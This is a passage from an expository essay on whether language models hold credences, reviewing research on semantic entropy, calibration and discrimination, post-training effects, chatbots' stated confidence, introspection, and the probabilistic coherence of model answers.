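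Their method treats two answers as meaning the same thing if each implies the other in the context of the question. A separate language model judges whether they do. They checked 300 of its judgements by hand and found that it was right on 92.7% of those from one set of questions and 95.5% of those from another.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, add a version that needs no access to the output probabilities, only the answers. Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with five answers in one group, three in another and two in the last. The method treats these shares as probabilities:

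−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03

The entropy is measured in nats because we use natural logarithms. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 if they all have the same meaning to about 2.30 if they all have different meanings.

Farquhar and his colleagues' method can group answers incorrectly. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

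Semantic entropy is designed to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they vary from run to run for no good reason. It can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, such as a common misconception from its training text. This is a serious limit for detecting errors, but it matters less for measuring confidence, because someone who has always believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia is confident despite being wrong.

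A better objection to using it as a measure of confidence is that the researchers, not the model, compare the ten answers. Each run starts afresh, without access to the others. Farquhar and his colleagues conclude that language models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) notes a similar theory about people, that we feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. But in that theory the comparison happens inside the person. To attribute decision confidence to a model, we would need to find something within a single run that reflects how much its answers would vary.

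### Calibration and discrimination

We can test any of these numbers for calibration and discrimination by checking them against the correct answers. Calibration is how closely the confidence matches how often the answers are right. Discrimination is how well the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, which is what Anna was doing when she marked the answers she doubted.

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

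| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.11

This model is overconfident in both bins, and its confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In our example, 45 of the 67 right answers but only 15 of the 33 wrong ones are in the upper bin, and the AUROC is about 0.61.

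A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Our model got 67% of its answers right, so if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.67, its ECE would be zero but its AUROC would be 0.5. If it had given 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, its AUROC would be a perfect 1 but its ECE would be about 0.32. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, was a milder example of the second case. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, even though the model was overconfident.

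Semantic entropy does fairly well at discrimination. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with other measures across 30 combinations of models and tasks, and its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning.

ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare because researchers can draw the bins differently. Some also count only the model's top answer, while others count every option.

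### Early results and a possible explanation

The first results were poor. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether three models' probabilities were calibrated on question answering, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had more success with models of up to 52 billion parameters. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The result depended on the question format. The models saw lettered options before answering and only had to produce a letter, so each answer was one token and no two options meant the same thing. This avoids most of the problems with bridge principles.

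However, in a multiple-choice format, a probability of 0.8 for option B may only show that B looks better to the model than A, C and D. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", the model had to judge whether any of the remaining options was right, and both accuracy and calibration got much worse.

In another test, closer to decision confidence, the model first answered a question in its own words. The researchers then showed it the question with its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true", which they call P(True). P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but with 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones.

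Why would a program trained to predict text end up calibrated? Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation. Imagine a group of questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. If we treat all the other answers as one alternative, its average loss is:

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

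If the model lowered the 0.7 to 0.6, its loss would fall to about 0.673. Training reduces the loss, so it should lead to this change if the change is easy to learn. An answer can be worded in many ways, so the model would have to adjust the probabilities for its first token according to how likely it was to end up giving, say, a "Paris" answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict good calibration when a model can tell from the question alone which answers it is likely to give.

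To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, in over 650 experiments on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Models that had only been pretrained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even the small ones. When the same models reasoned step by step through maths problems, they became *under*confident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many runs reached a different one. This underconfidence fits the prediction, because a model that has to work out an answer usually can't predict it beforehand.

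This is part of the positive account that Keeling and Street found missing in 2024. It gives a reason to expect the spread of a model's answers to match its accuracy. But Nakkiran and colleagues have fully proved only one step of the argument, and the spread can match accuracy without being a credence.

### What post-training does to the numbers

The explanation covers only training that rewards accurate prediction, but chatbots also go through post-training. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings looked badly calibrated. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes a similar finding, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites as evidence that post-training can hurt calibration even while accuracy improves.

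Newer models mostly show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models whose makers had released versions from before and after post-training. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and tested the post-trained versions both with plain text and in the chat format that ordinary users get. These are the ECE figures for the larger model in each family:

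| Model | Before post-training | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six models became more accurate but less well calibrated. On average, post-training added 13.1 percentage points to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 2.7.

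An example shows how rewards could do this. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and on questions like this those answers are right 60% and 40% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If it samples its answers, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always gives the likelier answer. Training that rewards only right answers will therefore push the 0.6 towards 1, although the answer is no more likely to be true.

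A quiz show contestant does the same thing. If she is 60% sure of "Canberra" and has to give one answer, she will say "Canberra" every time you ask. So after this kind of training, a probability of 0.99 may indicate which answer the model gives, not how likely it is to be right. This is a problem for both the rough rule and repeated sampling.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, make the related point that one answer may get nearly all the probability either because the evidence supports it or because later training happened to settle on it. To tell these cases apart, they train several variants of a model on the same data with different settings. They accept an answer only if its lowest probability across the variants is above the highest probability that any other answer gets in any variant. On multiple-choice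 tests, an answer met this standard on 73–91% of questions, and the accepted answers were right 89–98% of the time.

Post-training may distort the scale of the probabilities more than it destroys the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of their post-trained models on three sets of questions by raising the temperature to 2.5. On a true/false question, this turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.86 and one of 0.90 into about 0.71. The order stays the same, so the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before.

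*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a similar repair. Its method used a small model without post-training as a guide and cut the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%. But these repairs weaken the case for reading credences off the output at the training temperature, because these models' probabilities at that temperature need repair.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-training improved the confidence estimates of Qwen3 models at every size, with lower ECE and higher AUROC afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found much higher ECE after post-training in two models from the same family, so the result must depend partly on which versions, questions or measures researchers choose. The kind of post-training also matters. In one family that Nakkiran and colleagues tested,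 a version trained only to imitate good responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on people's preferences did not.

Most of this evidence comes from models smaller and older than the best chatbots of late 2026, because researchers need access to the output probabilities and, for these comparisons, to a version without post-training. The results may not apply to those chatbots.

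Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that P(True) depends on who seems to have given the answer. They showed a model a question with an answer placed either in the user's message or in the assistant's reply. The same answer received a P(True) 15.8 percentage points higher, on average, when it appeared in the assistant's reply. The researchers had supplied every answer, including the wrong ones, so the model hadn't worked out any of them. If P(True) were simply the model's credence in the answer, moving the answer between messages shouldn't have made a difference.

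### Calibrated without believing anything

A weather table can be well calibrated and can discriminate between wet and dry days without believing that it will rain. Suppose a table gives the chance of rain in a certain town as 30% on any day in April and 60% on any day in November. If the climate is stable, the table is well calibrated. It also discriminates, since wet days get the higher number more often than dry days do. With 100 days from each month, its AUROC would be about 0.65.

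So good calibration, even with good discrimination, doesn't show that a model has credences. Bad calibration doesn't show that it lacks them either, because a badly calibrated person can still be confident. For example, people who are wrong about a third of the things they are sure of are overconfident.

If a model's probabilities match its accuracy on new trivia questions, though, the network must be computing something related to its chance of being right. The weather table works because somebody sorted the days into months and counted, and the model has no such sorting to rely on for a new question.

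That might only reflect how hard the question is for anyone. A model could learn that questions about minor medieval bishops usually get wrong answers, much as the table has a row for November. Kadavath and colleagues, who considered this possibility, gave a model an extra output and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. Its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions, but fell to 0.624 when they trained it only on trivia and tested it on school maths problems.

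They then compared two models that were about equally capable but had been trained on different text. If the predictions reflected only general difficulty, they should have fitted both models equally well. Instead, each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The difference was small, but a question's difficulty for people in general can't explain it, so it is the kind of evidence the comparison with a library led us to look for. The result doesn't show that either model already used this information before the researchers trained it to make the predictions.

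## Ask the model how sure it is

Most people who use a chatbot never see its output probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is, as the Carnegie Mellon psychologists did. It will usually answer with a phrase or a number, which researchers call its verbal confidence.

### The Carnegie Mellon study

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies run between November 2023 and March 2025. In the first, 502 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted the winners of American football games over ten weeks. In the second, the day before the 2024 Oscars, 106 people predicted the winners of nine awards, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini, Bard's successor, each did so 15 times. After each prediction, the people and chatbots rated how likely it was to be right, and at the end they estimated how many they would get right.

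The chatbots estimated their own accuracy fairly well. ChatGPT got 66.4% of the football games right and had estimated 67.1%, while Bard got 56.7% and had estimated 65.7%. Gemini predicted an average of 6.13 Oscars correctly, exactly matching its estimate, while people got 3.65 and had expected 4.29.

The other three studies used questions that already had answers. Participants guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted, answered 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up, and answered 30 questions about an unnamed American university, such as whether its most expensive jacket cost more than $125. After a short practice round, they predicted how many they would get right. At the end, without having learned their scores, they estimated how many they had got right. Each chatbot did the drawing task 30 times and each quiz 100 times. These are the averages:

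| Task | Participants | Predicted | Right | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 drawings | 164 people | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
| 22 trivia questions | 110 people | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
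| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |
| 30 university questions | 110 people | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 |

In the drawing task, Gemini recognised fewer than one drawing in 20, and then raised its estimate of its score from about 10 to more than 14.

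In the paper's results, Haiku lowered its estimate in both quizzes and ended up closer to its real score each time, although according to the announcement only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. People also lowered their estimates in the trivia quiz, but they went too far and expected to have scored below 11, which is what someone guessing at random would get.

Cash and his colleagues measured calibration as the gap between each participant's estimate and score, ignoring its direction so that overestimates and underestimates wouldn't cancel out. If two people both score 12 but estimate 9 and 15, their average estimate is correct even though each is off by 3. By this measure, the chatbots did better than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally well in four and worse in seven.

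The researchers measured discrimination with AUROC, using participants' ratings of their individual answers. In the drawing task, it was between 0.74 and 0.79 for people and both chatbots. In the trivia quiz, it was lower: 0.65 for Sonnet and 0.50 for people, which is no better than chance.

After the three tasks, Gemini estimated that it had got 72%, 75% and 67% of the questions right, but its scores were 5%, 45% and 56%. ChatGPT's estimates were all between 76% and 81%. These look like stock answers that a fairly good contestant might give after any quiz. But Gemini's ratings of its individual guesses in the drawing task had an AUROC of 0.74, so it tended to give higher ratings to the few guesses that were right. Cash and his colleagues advise scepticism about this figure because Gemini got so few right (about 28 of 600). Still, it would be too strong to say that Gemini's stated confidence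 was entirely unrelated to its success.

A hundred runs of one chatbot also tend to give more similar answers than a hundred people would, so the study provides a lot of evidence about a few models and little about chatbots in general. Those models were old by late 2026, although Cash and colleagues saw no clear improvement between the versions they tested over a year and a half.

### Overconfidence depends on the questions

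*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and *under*confident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

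The usual explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose someone's accuracy falls from 95% on an easy test to 50% on a hard one, while their stated confidence falls only from 85% to 70%. They are underconfident on the first and overconfident on the second, even though they judge their confidence the same way on both. This fits much of the Carnegie Mellon table. Sonnet did well at trivia and underestimated its score, while Gemini failed at almost every drawing and overestimated its score by more than any other participant. A study that used only easy questions might have found chatbots underconfident.

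To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and his colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models then gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real probability from official US life tables. On average, the models gave a 34.2% chance that their guess was within one year, but the real probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, they gave an average of 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%.

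The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A model that gave the same number for every question would score about 1, and a model whose number fell exactly in step with its chances would score 0. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its stated confidence told users almost nothing about how hard a question was. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.053. Across all the reasoning models, the correlation between stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.)

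Haiku 3 and Gemini's drawings therefore don't show that language models always produce empty numbers. But the lifespan task is unusually favourable, because a model that knows the life tables can work out its chances as an actuary would, without any sense of how reliable its own memory or reasoning is. The result is better evidence that the model has a credence about human lifespans than that it has self-knowledge.

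### Why a stated number might report nothing

A stated number might depend on an estimate of whether the answer is right, but there are other ways to produce a plausible number.

One possibility is that the model is imitating calibrated people, which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) warned about in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. If a good weather forecaster's reports were in the training text, a model might learn to write "70%" wherever she would. About 70% of those forecasts would come true, but the estimate would be hers. Cash and colleagues also acknowledge that the chatbots may be "merely parroting" confidence judgments from their training text.

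Models do copy some of people's habits. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the numbers non-reasoning models gave in the lifespan task were multiples of 5%, as people's estimates often are. This shows where the models got their style of answering, but a rounded number may still be a real estimate, as when someone says "80%" instead of "78.3%".

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* provides stronger evidence of imitation. In the study, researchers told three models to answer as an expert or a layman, or as a person of a certain race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence changed in line with stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same. At least in these conditions, their stated confidence depended partly on who they were pretending to be. As with the flat-earther, though, a change of character doesn't show that the model has no estimate of its own.

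To test whether a model is only imitating people, we need questions that are hard for the model but not for people, or the reverse. Lin, Hilton and Evans used arithmetic because GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, was much worse than people at problems such as 2 × 3 × 7. They measured how often GPT-3 got each type of addition and subtraction right. They then trained it on about 10,000 of these questions. Each question came with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence level equal to its success rate on that type of question, which it was trained to state.

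Next, they tested the model on different questions, some of which had several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". They graded its stated probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better. The model averaged 0.220 on these questions, compared with 0.341 for a method that always stated the same probability. On multiplication and division, however, the model scored 0.155 and the constant method 0.153, so the model's probabilities were no better there.

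Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 couldn't have achieved this by copying how people hedge, because its strengths in maths are so different from theirs. The argument is good, but the researchers supplied the success rates that GPT-3 was trained on. The experiment shows that a model can learn to state numbers that fit its own abilities, not that chatbots do so without such training.

The Carnegie Mellon study is a weaker test, using models that the researchers hadn't trained. In the drawing task, ChatGPT and people tended to fail on the same words (the correlation was 0.87), so ChatGPT could have separated its right guesses from its wrong ones by hedging where people would. In the trivia quiz, none of the chatbots' results followed people's from question to question, but Sonnet's ratings still had an AUROC of 0.65. Copying people's hedging is a less convincing explanation there, but it's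 still possible because Sonnet's ratings were moderately correlated with people's.

Chance also affects the number. Suppose that after a certain answer a chatbot writes "90" with probability 0.5, "80" with probability 0.3 and "95" with probability 0.2. Three users might see three different numbers. We can reduce this variation by asking in many fresh conversations and taking the average, which here would approach 88. But averaging can't correct a number that is usually too high. Gemini's estimates after the drawing task had a standard deviation of 2.33, which is far too small to explain an average error of more than 13.

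Michael and his colleagues also suggest that if users prefer confident answers, training on their ratings may teach a model to state higher confidence numbers. In the Psychonomic Society's interview, Oppenheimer describes asking a chatbot to double-check its advice about submitting a paper and to make sure it was confident. It would reply that it had checked and was confident, "and then proceed to be wrong".

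A chatbot's stated confidence is of little use if it is high for nearly every answer. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o gave a high confidence score to 165 of its 166 right answers, but also to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Its answers were right 70% of the time overall and 71% of the time when its confidence was high, so a high score barely helped a reader judge whether an answer was right. Four of the five answers with lower scores were wrong. That is too few answers to prove anything, but it fits Cash's advice in the announcement to treat a chatbot's low confidence as a good sign that its answer can't be trusted.

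### A report has to depend on what it reports

Like the weather table's figures, a chatbot's stated numbers could be well calibrated without reporting a belief. A statement reports a state only if that state helped cause it.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, include this condition in their definition of introspection. They count a model's statement about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the statement. They don't require the model to be conscious.

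Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the condition with two requests to Google's Gemini. When they asked for a poem about elephants and a description of how it was written, the description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. They conclude that the description imitated how human writers talk about their work.

They then asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its own temperature setting was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote a strange sentence about hordes stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". The temperature had affected the sentence's style, which in turn affected the answer. They count this as a minimal case of introspection.

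Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up, you can correctly report that you have a fever. Your fever caused the reading and the reading caused your report, but you haven't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues say introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

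They also repeated the temperature test with four newer models and asked for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low temperature after a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models were also no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's when given the same information.

Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could judge its confidence by answering a question several times in private, comparing the answers and reporting more doubt when they differ. This would meet their condition but not the one that Song and colleagues propose, because a user could make the same comparison using no more computation.

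The stricter condition matters if we want to know whether it's worth asking the model instead of an independent checker, because the model then needs some advantage over the checker. But decision confidence, in the sense used here, doesn't require privileged access. A student who rereads her exam answer and notices a mistake becomes less confident in the answer, even though her teacher could have noticed the same mistake.

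The temperature test also shows that something irrelevant, such as the word "crazy", can easily override a real causal link. A similar check for confidence is to ask the same question in a cheerful or a doubtful tone, or to give the model a different persona. If the stated confidence changes a lot and the accuracy doesn't, the number mostly reflects something other than the model's chance of being right.

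*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires the internal state to influence the report inside the model, rather than through words the model has already written. A model that infers its temperature from a strange sentence it wrote therefore doesn't meet this condition. To test for it, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the report changes too. The Carnegie Mellon psychologists couldn't do that through a chat window.

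In the announcement, Oppenheimer says that we don't know exactly how these systems estimate their confidence, but that they appear not to introspect, "at least not skillfully". In the interview, he argues that chatbots lack the feeling that a task is easy or hard, because their estimates don't improve after they have done it. But Haiku's estimates did improve. And when a chatbot's estimates don't improve, we can't tell by asking whether it lacks any internal sign of difficulty or has one that doesn't affect the number it writes. Oppenheimer admits that he and his co-authors may not entirely agree about whether people and chatbots use the same processes.

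### Was the study worth doing?

People will read a model's confidence numbers and act on them, even if the forum commenter is right that the numbers mean nothing. Oppenheimer once asked ChatGPT which newspapers had more than a 30% chance of accepting an article of his. He followed its advice, and about 5% accepted. The commenter saw no point in researching the confidence of predictive text, but if such numbers are meaningless, users need to know that, and researchers can find out by comparing them with results.

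If the numbers do track something, then "overconfident" can be literally true of them, just as a clock can run fast only if it keeps time. A clock painted on a wall is usually wrong, but it isn't fast or slow. Gemini's estimate of its total score in the drawing task looks like the painted clock. DeepSeek-R1's numbers in the lifespan task are more like a working clock that runs fast, since they changed with the real probability but were slightly too high on average. Whether we can call the *model* overconfident too depends on whether its numbers come from an estimate inside it.

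Another commenter in the same thread replied that people treat a chatbot's output as if it came from a person, so researchers have to study it that way. This is a good reason to compare chatbots with people, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has confidence, any more than an audience's tears show that an actor is sad. The claim about how people treat chatbots has some support. Cash and his colleagues cite research in which people judged AI systems more confident than humans who gave the same answers. UC Irvine (2025) also reports that people misjudge how reliable chatbots' answers are.

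People can misread a chatbot's expressions of doubt because the same word may stand for different probabilities. A 2026 comparison found that "likely" means about 80% to chatbots and about 65% to people. If 80% of the answers a chatbot calls "likely" are right, it is well calibrated by its own use of the word, but its readers will trust those answers too little. If only 65% are right, the chatbot is overconfident, but its readers will happen to have the correct figure.

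A researcher who converts "likely" into 65% would wrongly call the first chatbot underconfident and the second well calibrated. It is safer to ask for a percentage, or to tell the chatbot what each word should mean before asking the question.

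## Check whether the model's answers fit together

A chatbot that gives Canberra an 80% chance of being Australia's capital should give "Canberra is not the capital" a 20% chance. It should still say roughly 80% if we reword the question, and it should advise a diplomat to look for the embassies in Canberra. A single number might be a stock answer, but a credence is a state that many answers depend on, so those answers should agree. Herrmann and Levinstein made coherence one of their four conditions for belief-like states inside a model, and we can also test for it from the outside by comparing the model's answers.

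### Betting against incoherent numbers

Recall the man who would pay 70 cents for a $1 ticket on rain and 50 cents for a $1 ticket on dry weather. These are his gains and losses in dollars:

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain (costs 0.70) | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| Ticket on dry weather (costs 0.50) | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.20 |

He loses 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In the 1930s the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a person is safe from Dutch books if and only if some set of probabilities obeying the usual rules fits all the prices that person accepts.

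Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this theorem to measure incoherence. They treat a model's stated probabilities as prices and calculate the profit an opponent could guarantee per unit staked. Against our bettor, an opponent who stakes half a unit on each ticket is sure to make 0.10. This figure also measures how far his numbers are from coherence. He could make them coherent by lowering 0.70 to 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.40, but at least one of them must move by 0.10 or more. Nobody actually trades with the model, and Andrews and Sarkar stress that the measure describes its responses, which may not match any beliefs it really has.

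Researchers showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. They asked each of the 14 questions in a fresh session. The most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.002 on average over 100 such sets. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, scored 0.199, which means that at least one of its 14 answers would typically have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. The models differed much less in accuracy.

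Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added sentences such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" to the questions, and the most disruptive one raised incoherence roughly tenfold. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had an effect. If the answers all came from one settled opinion about the stock, a remark about a phone should not make them contradict each other more.

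When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence nearly vanished. So the model can make its numbers agree when they're in the same prompt, but a person filling in a table can also make her numbers agree for a stock she has no opinion about. Answers from separate sessions are better evidence of a credence, because the model can't adjust one to match another.

### A statement and its negation

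*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether a model's answers followed several rules of probability, using 160 short texts. For most of the texts, the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of these three labels, the researchers asked the model whether it applied, whether it did *not* apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

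They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B. They read Qwen's confidence in two ways: from the output probability of "yes", and from the number it wrote when asked for one. Each system answered 480 pairs of questions consisting of a statement and its negation:

| System | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
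|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, output probability | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, stated number | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

Qwen's output probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". If bets paying 1 were priced at those probabilities, a bookmaker could buy both for 0.53 and be sure of collecting 1.

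Qwen's output probabilities favoured "no", while its stated numbers favoured "yes". So part of the incoherence must come from how researchers read the model, and if Qwen has a credence, at least one of the two readings distorts it. Step-by-step reasoning might have made Qwen's answers more coherent, but Li and colleagues switched it off.

Passing their tests wouldn't prove much either. As they point out, a system could satisfy every rule without reading the texts by answering 1/3 whenever asked whether a label applied and 2/3 whenever asked whether it didn't.

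### Rewording and real inconsistency

A model's answer may change with the wording of a question because the model has no settled view, or because it has one but expresses it unreliably. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tried to separate noise caused by wording from lasting inconsistency by asking seven models the same questions in three wordings.

Many of his questions required an intermediate judgement. For example, a model reads the track record of a news source and has to decide how likely its latest claim is to be true, which depends on whether the source is careful or careless. The probabilities should satisfy this rule:

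P(true) = P(careful) × P(true if careful) + P(careless) × P(true if careless)

A model might give the source a 60% chance of being careful, and the claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if the source is careless. Its probability that the claim is true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each number in a separate call and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied.

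The direct and implied answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gaps were larger for GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They averaged 0.26 for each model in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which is about 6.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would shrink them, but Gemini's tended to persist however Potash worded the question.

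GLM's results are compatible with the model having a single credence that it expresses noisily. Gemini's are harder to explain that way, because averaging out the noise would leave two different answers to the same question. In every model, larger gaps also went with larger errors, so users can treat an inconsistency as a warning about an answer they can't check.

The two best results also have a less interesting explanation. Potash gave the models the evidence they needed, sometimes including every number, and a model that correctly calculates each answer from scratch will be coherent without holding any opinion between calls. His comparisons also use only 90 items, but they show that some current models can be consistent across separate questions, which earlier models often weren't.

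### People fail these tests too

Psychologists have documented incoherent judgements in people for decades. In an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of Linda that fits a stereotype of a feminist. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

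Language models used to make similar mistakes. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgements often broke the rules of probability, and in the same systematic ways as people's. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books because it didn't recognise when two sentences meant the same thing.

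By 2025 at least one model was more coherent than people. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 a task that Americans had done before the 2020 presidential election, which was to judge how likely each candidate was to win certain states and combinations of states. They had it answer as 553 people with the same ages, genders, education and regions as the original participants. GPT-5 sometimes rated a combination as more likely than one of its parts but, unlike some people, never as more likely than both. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 1 almost perfectly, while people's often didn't. However, GPT-5 had probably learned the election results in training, and coherence is easier when the answers are close to 0 or 1.

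We therefore can't require credences to be perfectly coherent, or people would have none. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call it a fallacy to infer that a system has no mind because it performs poorly. They point out that small children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that children have thoughts.

But some failures do count against the claim that a model has a credence. If, on four days out of ten, a man says "no" when asked whether it will rain and "no" when asked whether it will stay dry, we can reasonably doubt that his answers report an opinion about the weather. Qwen's output probabilities were inconsistent in this way for 41% of the pairs. The people who judged Linda also made an error, but theirs followed from a consistent picture of her.

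### Which beliefs survive a challenge?

A model can assign two claims the same probability but hold one more firmly than the other. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) illustrates this with "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". If a model supports both equally strongly but also considers it possible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile.

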